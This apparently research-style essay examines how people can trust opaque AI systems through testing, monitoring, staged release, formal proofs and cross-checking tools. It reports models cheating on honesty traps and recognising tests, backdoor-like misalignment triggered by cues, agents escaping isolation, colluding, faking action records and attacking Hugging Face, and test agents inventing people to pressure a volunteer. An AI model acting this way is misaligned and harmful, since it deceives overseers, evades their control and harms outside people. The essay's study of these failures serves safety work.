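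Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next most honest model about 30%, which at first made peralice think Anthropic might have solved the problem. But some of the apparently honest solutions contained numbers that differed from the ones the model had reported, and Fable 5.2 exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, Fable 5.2 had become much better at avoiding traps but not much more honest, and a company that relied on traps would have measured a large improvement in honesty.

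Suppose a scheming model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the remaining trials provide any evidence, so the 3/n bound on its failure rate becomes 3/(n(1 − a)). If a is 43%, three million clean trials show a failure rate below about one in 570,000, which is nearly as good as the one in a million they would show if the model recognised no tests. If a is 99.9%, they show only a rate below one in a thousand.

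So at today's rates, awareness alone wouldn't ruin a very large set of tests. But the formula assumes that a model recognises harmless tests as often as important ones, which is probably too optimistic. Testers can easily imitate a request to fix a bug, but it is much harder to convincingly fake an opportunity to seize control of a company's computers, so the tests that a model recognises may well be the ones that matter most.

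The usual tests can also miss severe misalignment, as they did with deliberately misaligned models such as Hacker-Opus. If a misaligned model is as likely to pass a test as an aligned one, passing it, even many times, is no evidence of alignment.

### More realistic tests

Testers can make their tests harder to recognise, such as by filtering out unrealistic scenarios, and the tests have plenty of room to improve. In a 2025 study that Lermen cites, people given one transcript from a test and one from real use could have picked out the test about 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 83% of the time. (These figures restate a standard classifier score as a comparison of pairs.) Since people can spot tests this easily, better models will presumably learn to do so too. Even with a realism filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 said in around 9% of audits that it might be in a test.

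Realism can also make a test dangerous. When the UK's AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking abilities, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, as was its usual practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer provides internet access by default.

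This test worked as a measurement. A failure that happens in a fifth of runs is almost certain to appear within 43 runs, and the testers didn't need an elaborate theory of the model to find it. But they found it by letting it happen to outsiders. Nobody could use that approach to test whether a model would release a pathogen, so tests for the worst outcomes have to be somewhat less realistic.

### Watching models in use

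AI companies can keep collecting evidence about their models after release, as drug companies do after a drug goes on sale. Released models are used a great deal under real conditions, so one that behaves well only in tests would eventually behave badly in use, though someone would have to notice for the problem to be discovered.

Companies can already search for failures on a huge scale. Anthropic found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by having agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the company found the fourth incident, from January, only in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as bad. This scan came months after the events, and its result depends on how reliably Claude recognises a serious incident.

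Even when a monitor flags a problem quickly, people may not stop it in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automatic monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. During a larger incident, reviewers might not keep up at all. If monitors raised 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing about 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, clearing them would take almost two years, although staff would surely work faster in an emergency.

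Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws, such as a back door in some code, to measure how much the whole arrangement misses. American airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If monitors and reviewers catch all of 300 planted flaws, the 3/n rule implies that they probably miss fewer than 1% of flaws of that kind. Companies have started to test their automatic monitors this way, but none has published such a test of its human reviewers. The method can't measure how often people miss the kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant.

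### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the harm from surprises by releasing a model to a few users first, then to more. Drug developers do much the same when they move from small trials to large ones. But a clean record at one stage is weak evidence about a much larger one. If a model has a clean record over a million uses and the next stage adds ten million, the n/(n + m) formula gives only about a 9% chance that the larger stage will also be clean. Staging makes a failure smaller but doesn't prevent it, so it works well when the company can tolerate a failure and respond to it.

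In AI development, the small, early stage of deployment is also the most dangerous one for loss of control. Drug trials begin with small doses and close supervision, but AI companies usually deploy their most capable models internally first, where agents may have access to training code, evaluations and computing power. Pistillo and colleagues consider these internal systems the greatest risk for loss of control. Staging would help prevent this kind of failure only if a company restricted what agents can do internally.

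### Tests of what happens inside

Testers can also examine a model's internal states during a test. This is how Anthropic found Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, which the model rarely mentioned. If testers could read these states well enough, they could discard the trials that a model had recognised as tests, or repeat them with that awareness suppressed. This seems the most promising way to deal with evaluation awareness, because it doesn't require tests that look completely real.

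Testers who use internal readings to decide which behavioural results to believe rely partly on understanding the model, though they don't need to understand everything about it. They also need to know that the readings are accurate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Which failures people can afford to discover in use

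Whether behavioural testing is enough depends on the kind of failure. People can safely discover a flaw after release if they can see it, if it does limited harm each time, and if they can correct it before it does much more. OpenAI's goblins met all three conditions. Many ordinary bugs, wrong answers and bad habits do too, and London's argument largely holds for them. A company that insisted on a full explanation before every release would lose real benefits for little added safety.

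Hidden failures are different because they don't show up in a model's record, however long it is. If a model deliberately did slightly worse work on safety research, more experience with it wouldn't reveal this unless people had an independent way to tell how good the research should have been.

Testing a system in use is least suitable for failures that people can't reverse. Lermen argues that a misaligned system with strongly superhuman abilities might misrepresent its intentions and prevent its developer from pausing it, retraining it or going back to an earlier model. People can't estimate the rate of such a failure by waiting for it to happen, because they may not recover from the first one.

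The best hope for an empirical approach is that smaller failures come first. The incidents of 2026 did real but limited harm, and Anthropic responded by adding tests and raising its estimate of the risk. If visible incidents like these always come before a catastrophe, people may be able to learn from them in time. Such warnings are plausible for accidents, since minor ones tend to be much more common than severe ones, but less plausible for a scheming model, which would have strong reason to avoid small failures that would give it away.

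## Knowing what to test for in a system nobody understands

Testers can measure how often a failure happens only if they have thought of it beforehand or recognise it when it happens. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of failures that developers of AI agents already know about, such as leaking secret keys and deleting important databases. Developers can count how often these happen, fix the cause and plan for the next time. They can't do this for a hazard nobody has thought of, and running more tests for leaked keys won't help.

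People usually discover this second kind of hazard by understanding a mechanism. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but hadn't considered that a moderate wind could start the deck twisting and then make the twisting worse. Once engineers understood what caused the twisting, they knew to test models of new bridges in wind tunnels.

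AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will generalise from its training, but they can know what it was trained on. A study from April 2026 suggests how much that knowledge helps.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for the broad misbehaviour that models can learn from narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. The first two are mixing the bad data with good data and training the model on good data afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to become malicious in general. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude.

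In the standard evaluation, each model answered eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. The researchers then added cues that resembled the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in four experiments. In the last one, the training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, which is similar to inoculation.

| Bad data and remedy | Model | Ordinary questions | Cue | With the cue |
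|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes, 20% of a set of normal recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | The question mentions the sea or fish | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code, 20% of a set of helpful chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | An instruction to answer in a code template | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | The same template | 0.41% |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | The question is framed as class material | 7.1% |

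The first model was trained on recipes that contained poison only if the dish contained fish. It gave normal answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. A year earlier, some of the same researchers had tested models trained on the teaching data and found no broad misalignment.

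Inoculation produced the strangest cues. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models given that format called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so 1% of the time or less. But when the test included the same instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led them to call themselves Hitler at substantial rates.

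The remedies still did some good. Training on 10,000 helpful chats left very little misbehaviour even with the cue. Inoculation also worked better under conditions closer to a company's own training. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from its own output, the rate under the original instruction was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's output. These were all small experiments without reinforcement learning, so the percentages probably don't carry over to commercial models. Worryingly, a clean result on the ordinary questions was compatible with anything from almost no hidden misbehaviour to a great deal of it.

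### Whether a tester could have guessed

Someone testing a coding assistant would probably have tried a code template. Nobody would have thought of fishing trips without knowing about the recipes.

A tester might happen to ask about the sea. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns it, and the model misbehaves on 5% of those. By the 3/n rule, the tester would need about 60,000 ordinary questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. A tester who knew about the recipes could ask only about the sea, and would need about 60 questions for the same chance. Dubiński and colleagues likewise think that someone without the training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching every possible cue may be impractical.

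Having the data isn't always enough, though. Owain Evans, who worked on the study, told Qureshi in a mid-2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast that a filter checking the Hitler answers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. A person who saw the whole set might recognise someone as famous as Hitler, but would have more trouble with an obscure figure, and Evans's team got similar results with early US presidents. Even someone who spotted Hitler would be unlikely to have predicted that telling the model to avoid unexpected characters would make it adopt his persona. So people who know the training data can devise some very good tests, but there will be other hazards that nobody would think of.

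### Estimating what the tests have missed

Testers can estimate how likely they are to meet a new kind of fault without knowing what it will be. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) it came out of codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Sort the faults in a sample of n cases into kinds, and let f₁ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Then:

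chance that the next case shows a new kind of fault ≈ f₁/n

If testers read 10,000 transcripts and find 40 kinds of fault that each appear once, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

The reasoning behind this is simplest if no transcript has more than one fault. In 40 of the 10,000 transcripts, the fault appears in no other transcript, so it would be new to someone who had read only the other 9,999. The next transcript to arrive is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 10,000, so the chance that it contains a new fault is about 40 in 10,000.

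On average the estimate is slightly too high, which is safer than being too low, so *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends it for deciding when to release software. But a single estimate can still be too low. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 users, the estimate fell below the true figure in nearly half of the samples. A general guarantee, restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), limits the error at 10,000 cases to about five percentage points with 95% confidence. The real error is usually smaller, because the guarantee has to cover every possible pattern of faults, but for an estimate of 0.4% the guarantee still allows a true figure as high as about 5.4%.

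Li and colleagues give a tighter bound, which a developer can check after every test without invalidating the statistics. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

Somebody also has to decide which faults count as the same kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies a related estimate to data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing the data by activity gave 14 kinds of situation. Also dividing it by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and more of the data fell into kinds with too few examples. Similarly, a tester who files every false statement under "dishonesty" will soon stop finding new kinds of fault. Li and colleagues suggest that a fault could count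 as new if the existing fixes wouldn't deal with it. This is sensible, but applying it takes some understanding of what causes the fault.

The estimate fails if the sample differs from actual use in ways the testers don't know about. Someone who asked the fish model only the ordinary questions would find no faults, so f₁ and the estimated risk would both be zero, however faulty the model's answers to people in the fishing industry were. If testers know the difference, they can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of task they have tested too rarely, but this can't help with a kind of task they never tested. Tests written by an AI system have a similar problem. *STADS* (2018) applied the formula to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, the estimate then applies to the next input the machine generates,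 which may be little like what a user does next.

The estimate also fails if the checker always misses some failures, because those never enter the count. For example, sabotage of safety research that reviewers couldn't detect would add nothing to the estimate. Li and colleagues therefore require every real failure to have some chance of being checked reliably. Even a correct estimate gives only the chance of a new fault and doesn't measure how serious it would be. The fault could be as minor as the goblins or as serious as an attack on another company.

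### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

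The evaluators hadn't foreseen that hundreds of stuck agents would find each other, divide up the work and attack another company, even though the contributing factors were familiar. Developers knew that models cheat on tests, and OpenAI had trained some of its agents to work together. OpenAI could also have known that many of the tasks might be impossible, since none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

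The agents' motives were harder still to guess. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, though METR found only small trials of this.

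Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, initially expected that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five such mistakes, including misjudging the scale of the attack and the agents' willingness to make sacrifices for each other. So even a specialist who already knew about the attack misunderstood it at first.

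OpenAI took almost two months to understand what the agents were doing. One of its teams noticed them exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know that the messages mattered. Their repairs incidentally wiped the message board, but the agents had built another by July 8, after the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert about unusual activity on its internal systems came on July 19, and staff connected it to the intrusion the next day.

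A better understanding of the training might have suggested the hazard. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of teaching agents to collaborate. It later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that such messages had become more common as the run went on. Anyone following that closely would have had a reason to test whether isolated agents stay isolated, though this is much easier to say in hindsight.

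OpenAI also says that its current monitors of models' written reasoning, which weren't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence that OpenAI should have been running monitors, but weaker evidence that they would catch the next surprise, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the attack.

### Searching without a list

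Auditors can look for problems without specifying them in advance, as the teams hunting for hidden objectives did. Dubiński and colleagues suggest a tool called SURF, which uses the structure of the training data to look for unintended behaviour, but auditors would again need access to that data. Tools that read a model's internal activity might not need the data, although Evans is less optimistic that they can find a hidden behaviour when the cue that triggers it is absent.

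AI agents can carry out searches that are too large for people. METR's three investigators had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One described a plainly deceptive act in the attack without making clear that it was deceptive. The agents also weren't independent, because GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the attackers, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it.

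Realistic tests can reveal behaviour that nobody planned to measure. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test later that July, including the runs of Mythos 5 that affected outsiders. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, and AISI had not anticipated how severe these actions would be. One agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Pachocki notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had refrained from manipulating people, so a tester who used that attack as a guide might well not have tested for manipulation.

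AISI discovered the problem because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Alarms like this are useful against unknown hazards because they respond to an effect whatever its cause, but they work only if the effect shows up where people are watching.

### Learning from incidents

Once one organisation reports a surprise, every other organisation can test for it, but this takes time. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. When the agents at AISI acted between July 25 and 28, they still had open internet access, and there was no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

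Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them, and OpenAI's warning signs from May did not. The company now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

An incident report is more useful for finding new hazards if it explains what caused the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside investigators try to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it. METR's own investigation of the attack didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Without that information, other developers learn to look for message boards, but not which of their own training methods might produce equally bad behaviour in another form. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

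### Hazard analysis and hard limits

Engineers look for hazards before accidents happen. In a hazard and operability study, which the chemical industry developed in the 1960s, a team goes through the design of a plant section by section and asks what would happen if there were no flow, more flow, reversed flow and so on. The questions come from a fixed list of words, which forces the team to consider possibilities they would otherwise dismiss.

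Such a team could have done useful work on OpenAI's tests. The design called for no communication between agents, so the team would have had to ask what would happen if agents did communicate, and which shared services they might use. The team could answer that without understanding the model's weights, but it would need an accurate picture of the pipeline, which people may not have if agents built much of it. The method is also of little use inside the model, because nobody can list the model's parts and what each should do.

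The remaining option is to limit what a system can do, whatever is wrong with it. AISI now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit the possible damage in advance. An agent with no connection to the outside world can't attack another company, even for a reason nobody has thought of. This is the best of the replies for dangerous tests, because barriers are much easier for people to understand than models.

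But barriers have unknown faults too. OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environment through weaknesses nobody knew about, even though the company had tested it. Simpler barriers with fewer shared services would leave fewer weaknesses to discover, but they are much easier to impose on a test than on an agent that does AI research, which needs code, data and computing power to be useful. An agent that writes training data for the next model can also pass on a flaw without exceeding its permissions.

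## What proofs and exact checks can settle without human understanding

OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment through weaknesses that the company's tests had missed. A proof can rule out every weakness of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. In formal verification, a machine checks a proof that a system meets its specification, an exact statement of what the system must do. Writing these proofs used to take experts years, so hardly anyone did it. Now that agents can write them, people may be able to rely on much AI-built work that none of them can follow.

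### Why nobody has to read the proof

Checking a proof takes no ingenuity if its steps are small enough, even when finding it took a great deal. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, every step applies one of a short list of rules to something already established. One rule, for example, allows Q to be concluded from P and "P implies Q". A small program called the kernel checks the symbols in each step against the rules, whatever P and Q are about, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't fit. So it hardly matters who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can hallucinate nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

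In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Reading one line every five seconds, 40 hours a week, would take a person almost nine years. But because a computer checks the proof, most of what a person has to read is the statement of the theorem, which fits on one line.

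A reader also has to check the definitions and assumptions. If a "safe" program is defined as one that doesn't crash in its first zero steps, then every program counts as safe, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement follows from them. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, it listed the main theorems and the assumptions each one used. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that this left twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the real problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) observed. OpenAI's file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so agents apparently did even this check at first.

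The kernel can have bugs too. People have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof checker now called Rocq. Nobody is likely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a model rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit one, as models learn to exploit loopholes in coding tests. Checking proofs with a second, independently written kernel makes this much harder, and OpenAI's August release supported that check.

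### Certainty before understanding

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that for any small ε, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than ε of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

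OpenAI published an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with a version checked in Lean. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results in the same release yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra what one central component achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims throughout the paper.

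Other researchers could use the theorem straight away, since they only needed to know that it was true. They couldn't rely on the results without a Lean version in the same way. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of those "could have issues", and the only way to find them is for someone to follow the argument. Moshkovitz also wanted to know why the proof works and whether a more natural one exists, which she can't learn from Lean. Similarly, in AI development, a proof is enough for an engineer who needs a routine to be correct, but it doesn't help much with working out what could go wrong next.

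### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Software has messier specifications than mathematics. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, each of which tries many inputs at a chosen entry point in the program and looks for a crash. The project converted these tests into theorems that no input causes a crash.

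EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

The proofs totaled about 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 750,000 lines for each entry point, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. While attempting the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

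However, a library that turned every photograph into the same grey square would satisfy the theorem, as long as it never crashed. Ruling that out requires a fuller specification, which sometimes exists. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't cover faults in a real chip or versions of the library compiled for other processors.

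This sort of boundary has already caused trouble. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm highly critical of the developers, describes a bug in a low-level component of a formally verified cryptographic library. The developers could correctly say the bug was in the lower layer, but the library's users still got wrong outputs. A week later, Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, announced clearer documentation of what the company Cryspen verifies in its cryptographic code and against which specifications.

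Specifications can also leave things out. Vaughan (2026) describes security software for which agents wrote all 77,700 lines of code and the proofs, while a person set the direction and compared the specifications with published standards. The checker confirmed 49,280 claims about the code, but three defects still got through. In one, the agent had fixed an encoding at two bits per number, which is wrong for some versions of the standard, and none of the confirmed claims ruled that out.

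### Bun and its million assertions

When no specification exists, an old program can serve as one. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The new program was supposed to do whatever the old one did. Bun's tests made over a million assertions about its behaviour and were written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. Sumner, Bun's creator, merged the new code once all the tests passed, without skipping or deleting any.

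Users then found regressions that the tests, with their million assertions, had missed. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. That is few for a program of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. One regression came from an agent leaving a temporary value of 64 where the old code used 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit that limit, though evidently no test did.

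The port did get one exact check. Rust's compiler rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, a common cause of crashes in the old version. This check covers every possible input, except in blocks that the programmer marks as unsafe, which make up about 4% of the new code.

In principle, developers could also prove that a translation matches the original. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a program in Rocq and automatically generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy, so people don't have to write a new specification for every program. But a correct translation also preserves the original's mistakes. Bun's port carried over an off-by-one error from the Zig code. If a company translated its training code this way, and the original wrongly applied a penalty to the model's reasoning, the translation would do the same and the proof would still be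 valid.

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, so agents already use a program that other agents rewrote. Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old, but not all of it.

### Which parts of AI development have a specification

Much of the numerical code in AI development has a clear definition of a correct result. When a model chooses its next word, for example, software often picks the K most probable candidates, and the result is correct if nothing left out is more probable than anything included. Anthropic once had a bug in this step. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* presents a method that borrows ideas from proof to find such errors. Ordinary random testing needs a thousand times as many tests to find a bug that is a thousand times rarer. The testing effort for Theorem's method grows only with the logarithm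 of the rarity, so the same change adds a fixed amount of effort.

Access rules are another good candidate for proof. "No agent can write to the folder that holds the evaluation results" is a precise statement about a computer system, however clever the agent is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends proofs for the infrastructure used in AI training and research because agents may attack it in ways people can't fully monitor. It also says that proofs can't remove every risk.

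A company can also check exactly whether a training run is reproducible. If it records the run's code, data and random seeds, someone else can repeat part of the run and compare the resulting weights bit by bit. This requires the hardware to add numbers in the same order each time, which takes some effort on thousands of chips. A match is strong evidence that the record is complete and that nobody altered the weights afterwards, but not that the data was good.

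The most useful case may be the mistake that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all made, where training accidentally graded a model's reasoning. Let R(c, a) be the reward for an attempt with reasoning c and final answer a. The rule that training must never grade the reasoning then becomes:

R(c, a) = R(c′, a) for every c, c′ and a

In other words, the reward must stay the same if the reasoning is swapped and the answer is kept. This is a statement about code, so a developer could try to prove it. Even a test would have helped with Anthropic's error, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought. If exposure always affected the score, swapping the reasoning in 36 random attempts would have had a 95% chance of revealing the error. A proof would also have covered the earlier error, which affected far fewer attempts. But someone first has to realise that this rule matters, which requires understanding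 what training does to a model.

For other questions, nobody can write the equation. The code for the reward that produced OpenAI's goblins could have been flawless, because the fault lay in what the model learned from it. To prove that a model will learn the right thing from a reward, a developer would need a theory that predicts the model's behaviour in new situations from its training. To prove that a model is honest, a developer would have to define its beliefs exactly in terms of its weights and compare them with what it says. The same difficulty affects any research task whose results humans tend to misjudge.

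### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their programme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be a probability. If W is the world model, A the AI system and S the specification, the verifier might show that:

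P(A violates S, given W) ≤ ε

This could work without anyone understanding A, but people would need to understand W and S. For example, an opaque model could propose a plan for running a power grid, and a simple gatekeeper could refuse any plan without a valid proof.

Critics mostly doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model (W) or safety specification (S). A proof about a world model holds in the real world only as far as the model is accurate, and nobody has an accurate model of how a human body responds to a new pathogen or how a population responds to persuasion. Defenders can answer that W may include uncertainty, and that a rough bound is better than none. That answer seems right for a power grid, where engineers already have good models. For AI development, W would have to predict how a training run changes the next model's behaviour, and no existing science can make that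 prediction.

Since 2024, AI has greatly reduced the human work needed for formal verification. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person used a fleet of AI agents to build and verify a computing stack, from an application down to a chip design, in five weeks. That person specialized in formal methods, though, and probably knew better than most what to ask for.

Progress on specifications has been slower. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when AI systems translate ordinary language into formal statements, the results are usually well formed but often mean the wrong thing. In *VeriBench* (2026), the coding agents Codex and Claude Code wrote Lean files that all passed Lean's basic checks, but their theorems covered at most an estimated 16% of what the reference theorems covered. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with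 Claude* reports that the definitions and theorem statements took more human effort than the proofs. Most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them.

The survey also found that only runtime monitoring, which checks each action as an agent takes it, had reached real products. The guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that handled transactions for customers, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to a safe result.

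### What people would still have to read

A company that used proofs widely could spare its staff a great deal of reading, which matters when agents write thousands of times more than people can review. In the library project, staff could read 239 theorems and the definitions behind them instead of 180 million lines of proof. They would not need to trust the agent that wrote the proof.

Proof checking makes the specifications a more attractive target. A scheming agent would find it very hard to get a false theorem past two independent kernels, but it could write a weak theorem and give it a reassuring name. *FormalJudge* (2026), which proposes formal checks on agents' behaviour, acknowledges that its methods could help someone design agents that satisfy a specification while pursuing hidden objectives. The people who read the specifications therefore need to understand the system well enough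 to notice what is missing, and they may lose that ability if agents do all the underlying work.

Exact checks help most with flaws in shared code, which survive when a company restarts training from a clean model. If developers proved the important properties of their training and evaluation code, they could find nearly all the flaws that violate those properties before the next generation of models. Flaws that pass through data are much harder to catch this way. For example, number sequences taught models to like owls even though every sequence had passed an exact check of its format.

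## Using AI tools to explain and check AI-built systems

Much of what agents produce in AI development, such as training data, research plans and summaries of experiments, has no specification that anyone could prove it meets. People increasingly ask another AI system to read it instead, as roon described OpenAI's staff doing with a second copy of Astra. If people can follow an AI-built system only through AI explanations and reviews, they can trust the system only as far as they trust those tools. The tools often come from the same company as the agents that built the system, and sometimes have the same weights.

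Scientists routinely rely on instruments to see things they couldn't see otherwise, so using AI to check AI may be less circular than it looks. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed small dark bodies that appeared in blood platelets under an electron microscope. The microscope might have created them. But a fluorescence microscope, which works on quite different physics, showed bodies in the same places, and it would have been a ridiculous coincidence for both instruments to produce the same error in the same places. A matching result from a second electron microscope of the same kind would have been much less convincing.

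Relying on a tool becomes dangerous when whatever caused the fault in the system also makes the tool miss it.

### The compiler that hid its own back door

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer runs. The compiler is a program too, and programmers usually compile each new version of it with the previous one.

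Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a back door that would let him in. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which caused the compiler to add both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. People could read every line of source code for the compiler and the password program without finding anything wrong, but every new compiler would still contain the alterations.

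David Wheeler tested a remedy in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. People who suspect compiler A first compile its source code with an unrelated compiler, B. This produces a new compiler that should behave like A, although its machine code will differ because B produced it. They then use the new compiler to compile A's source code again. The result should match A's own machine code bit for bit if A has not been tampered with, but will differ if A contains Thompson's trick and B doesn't.

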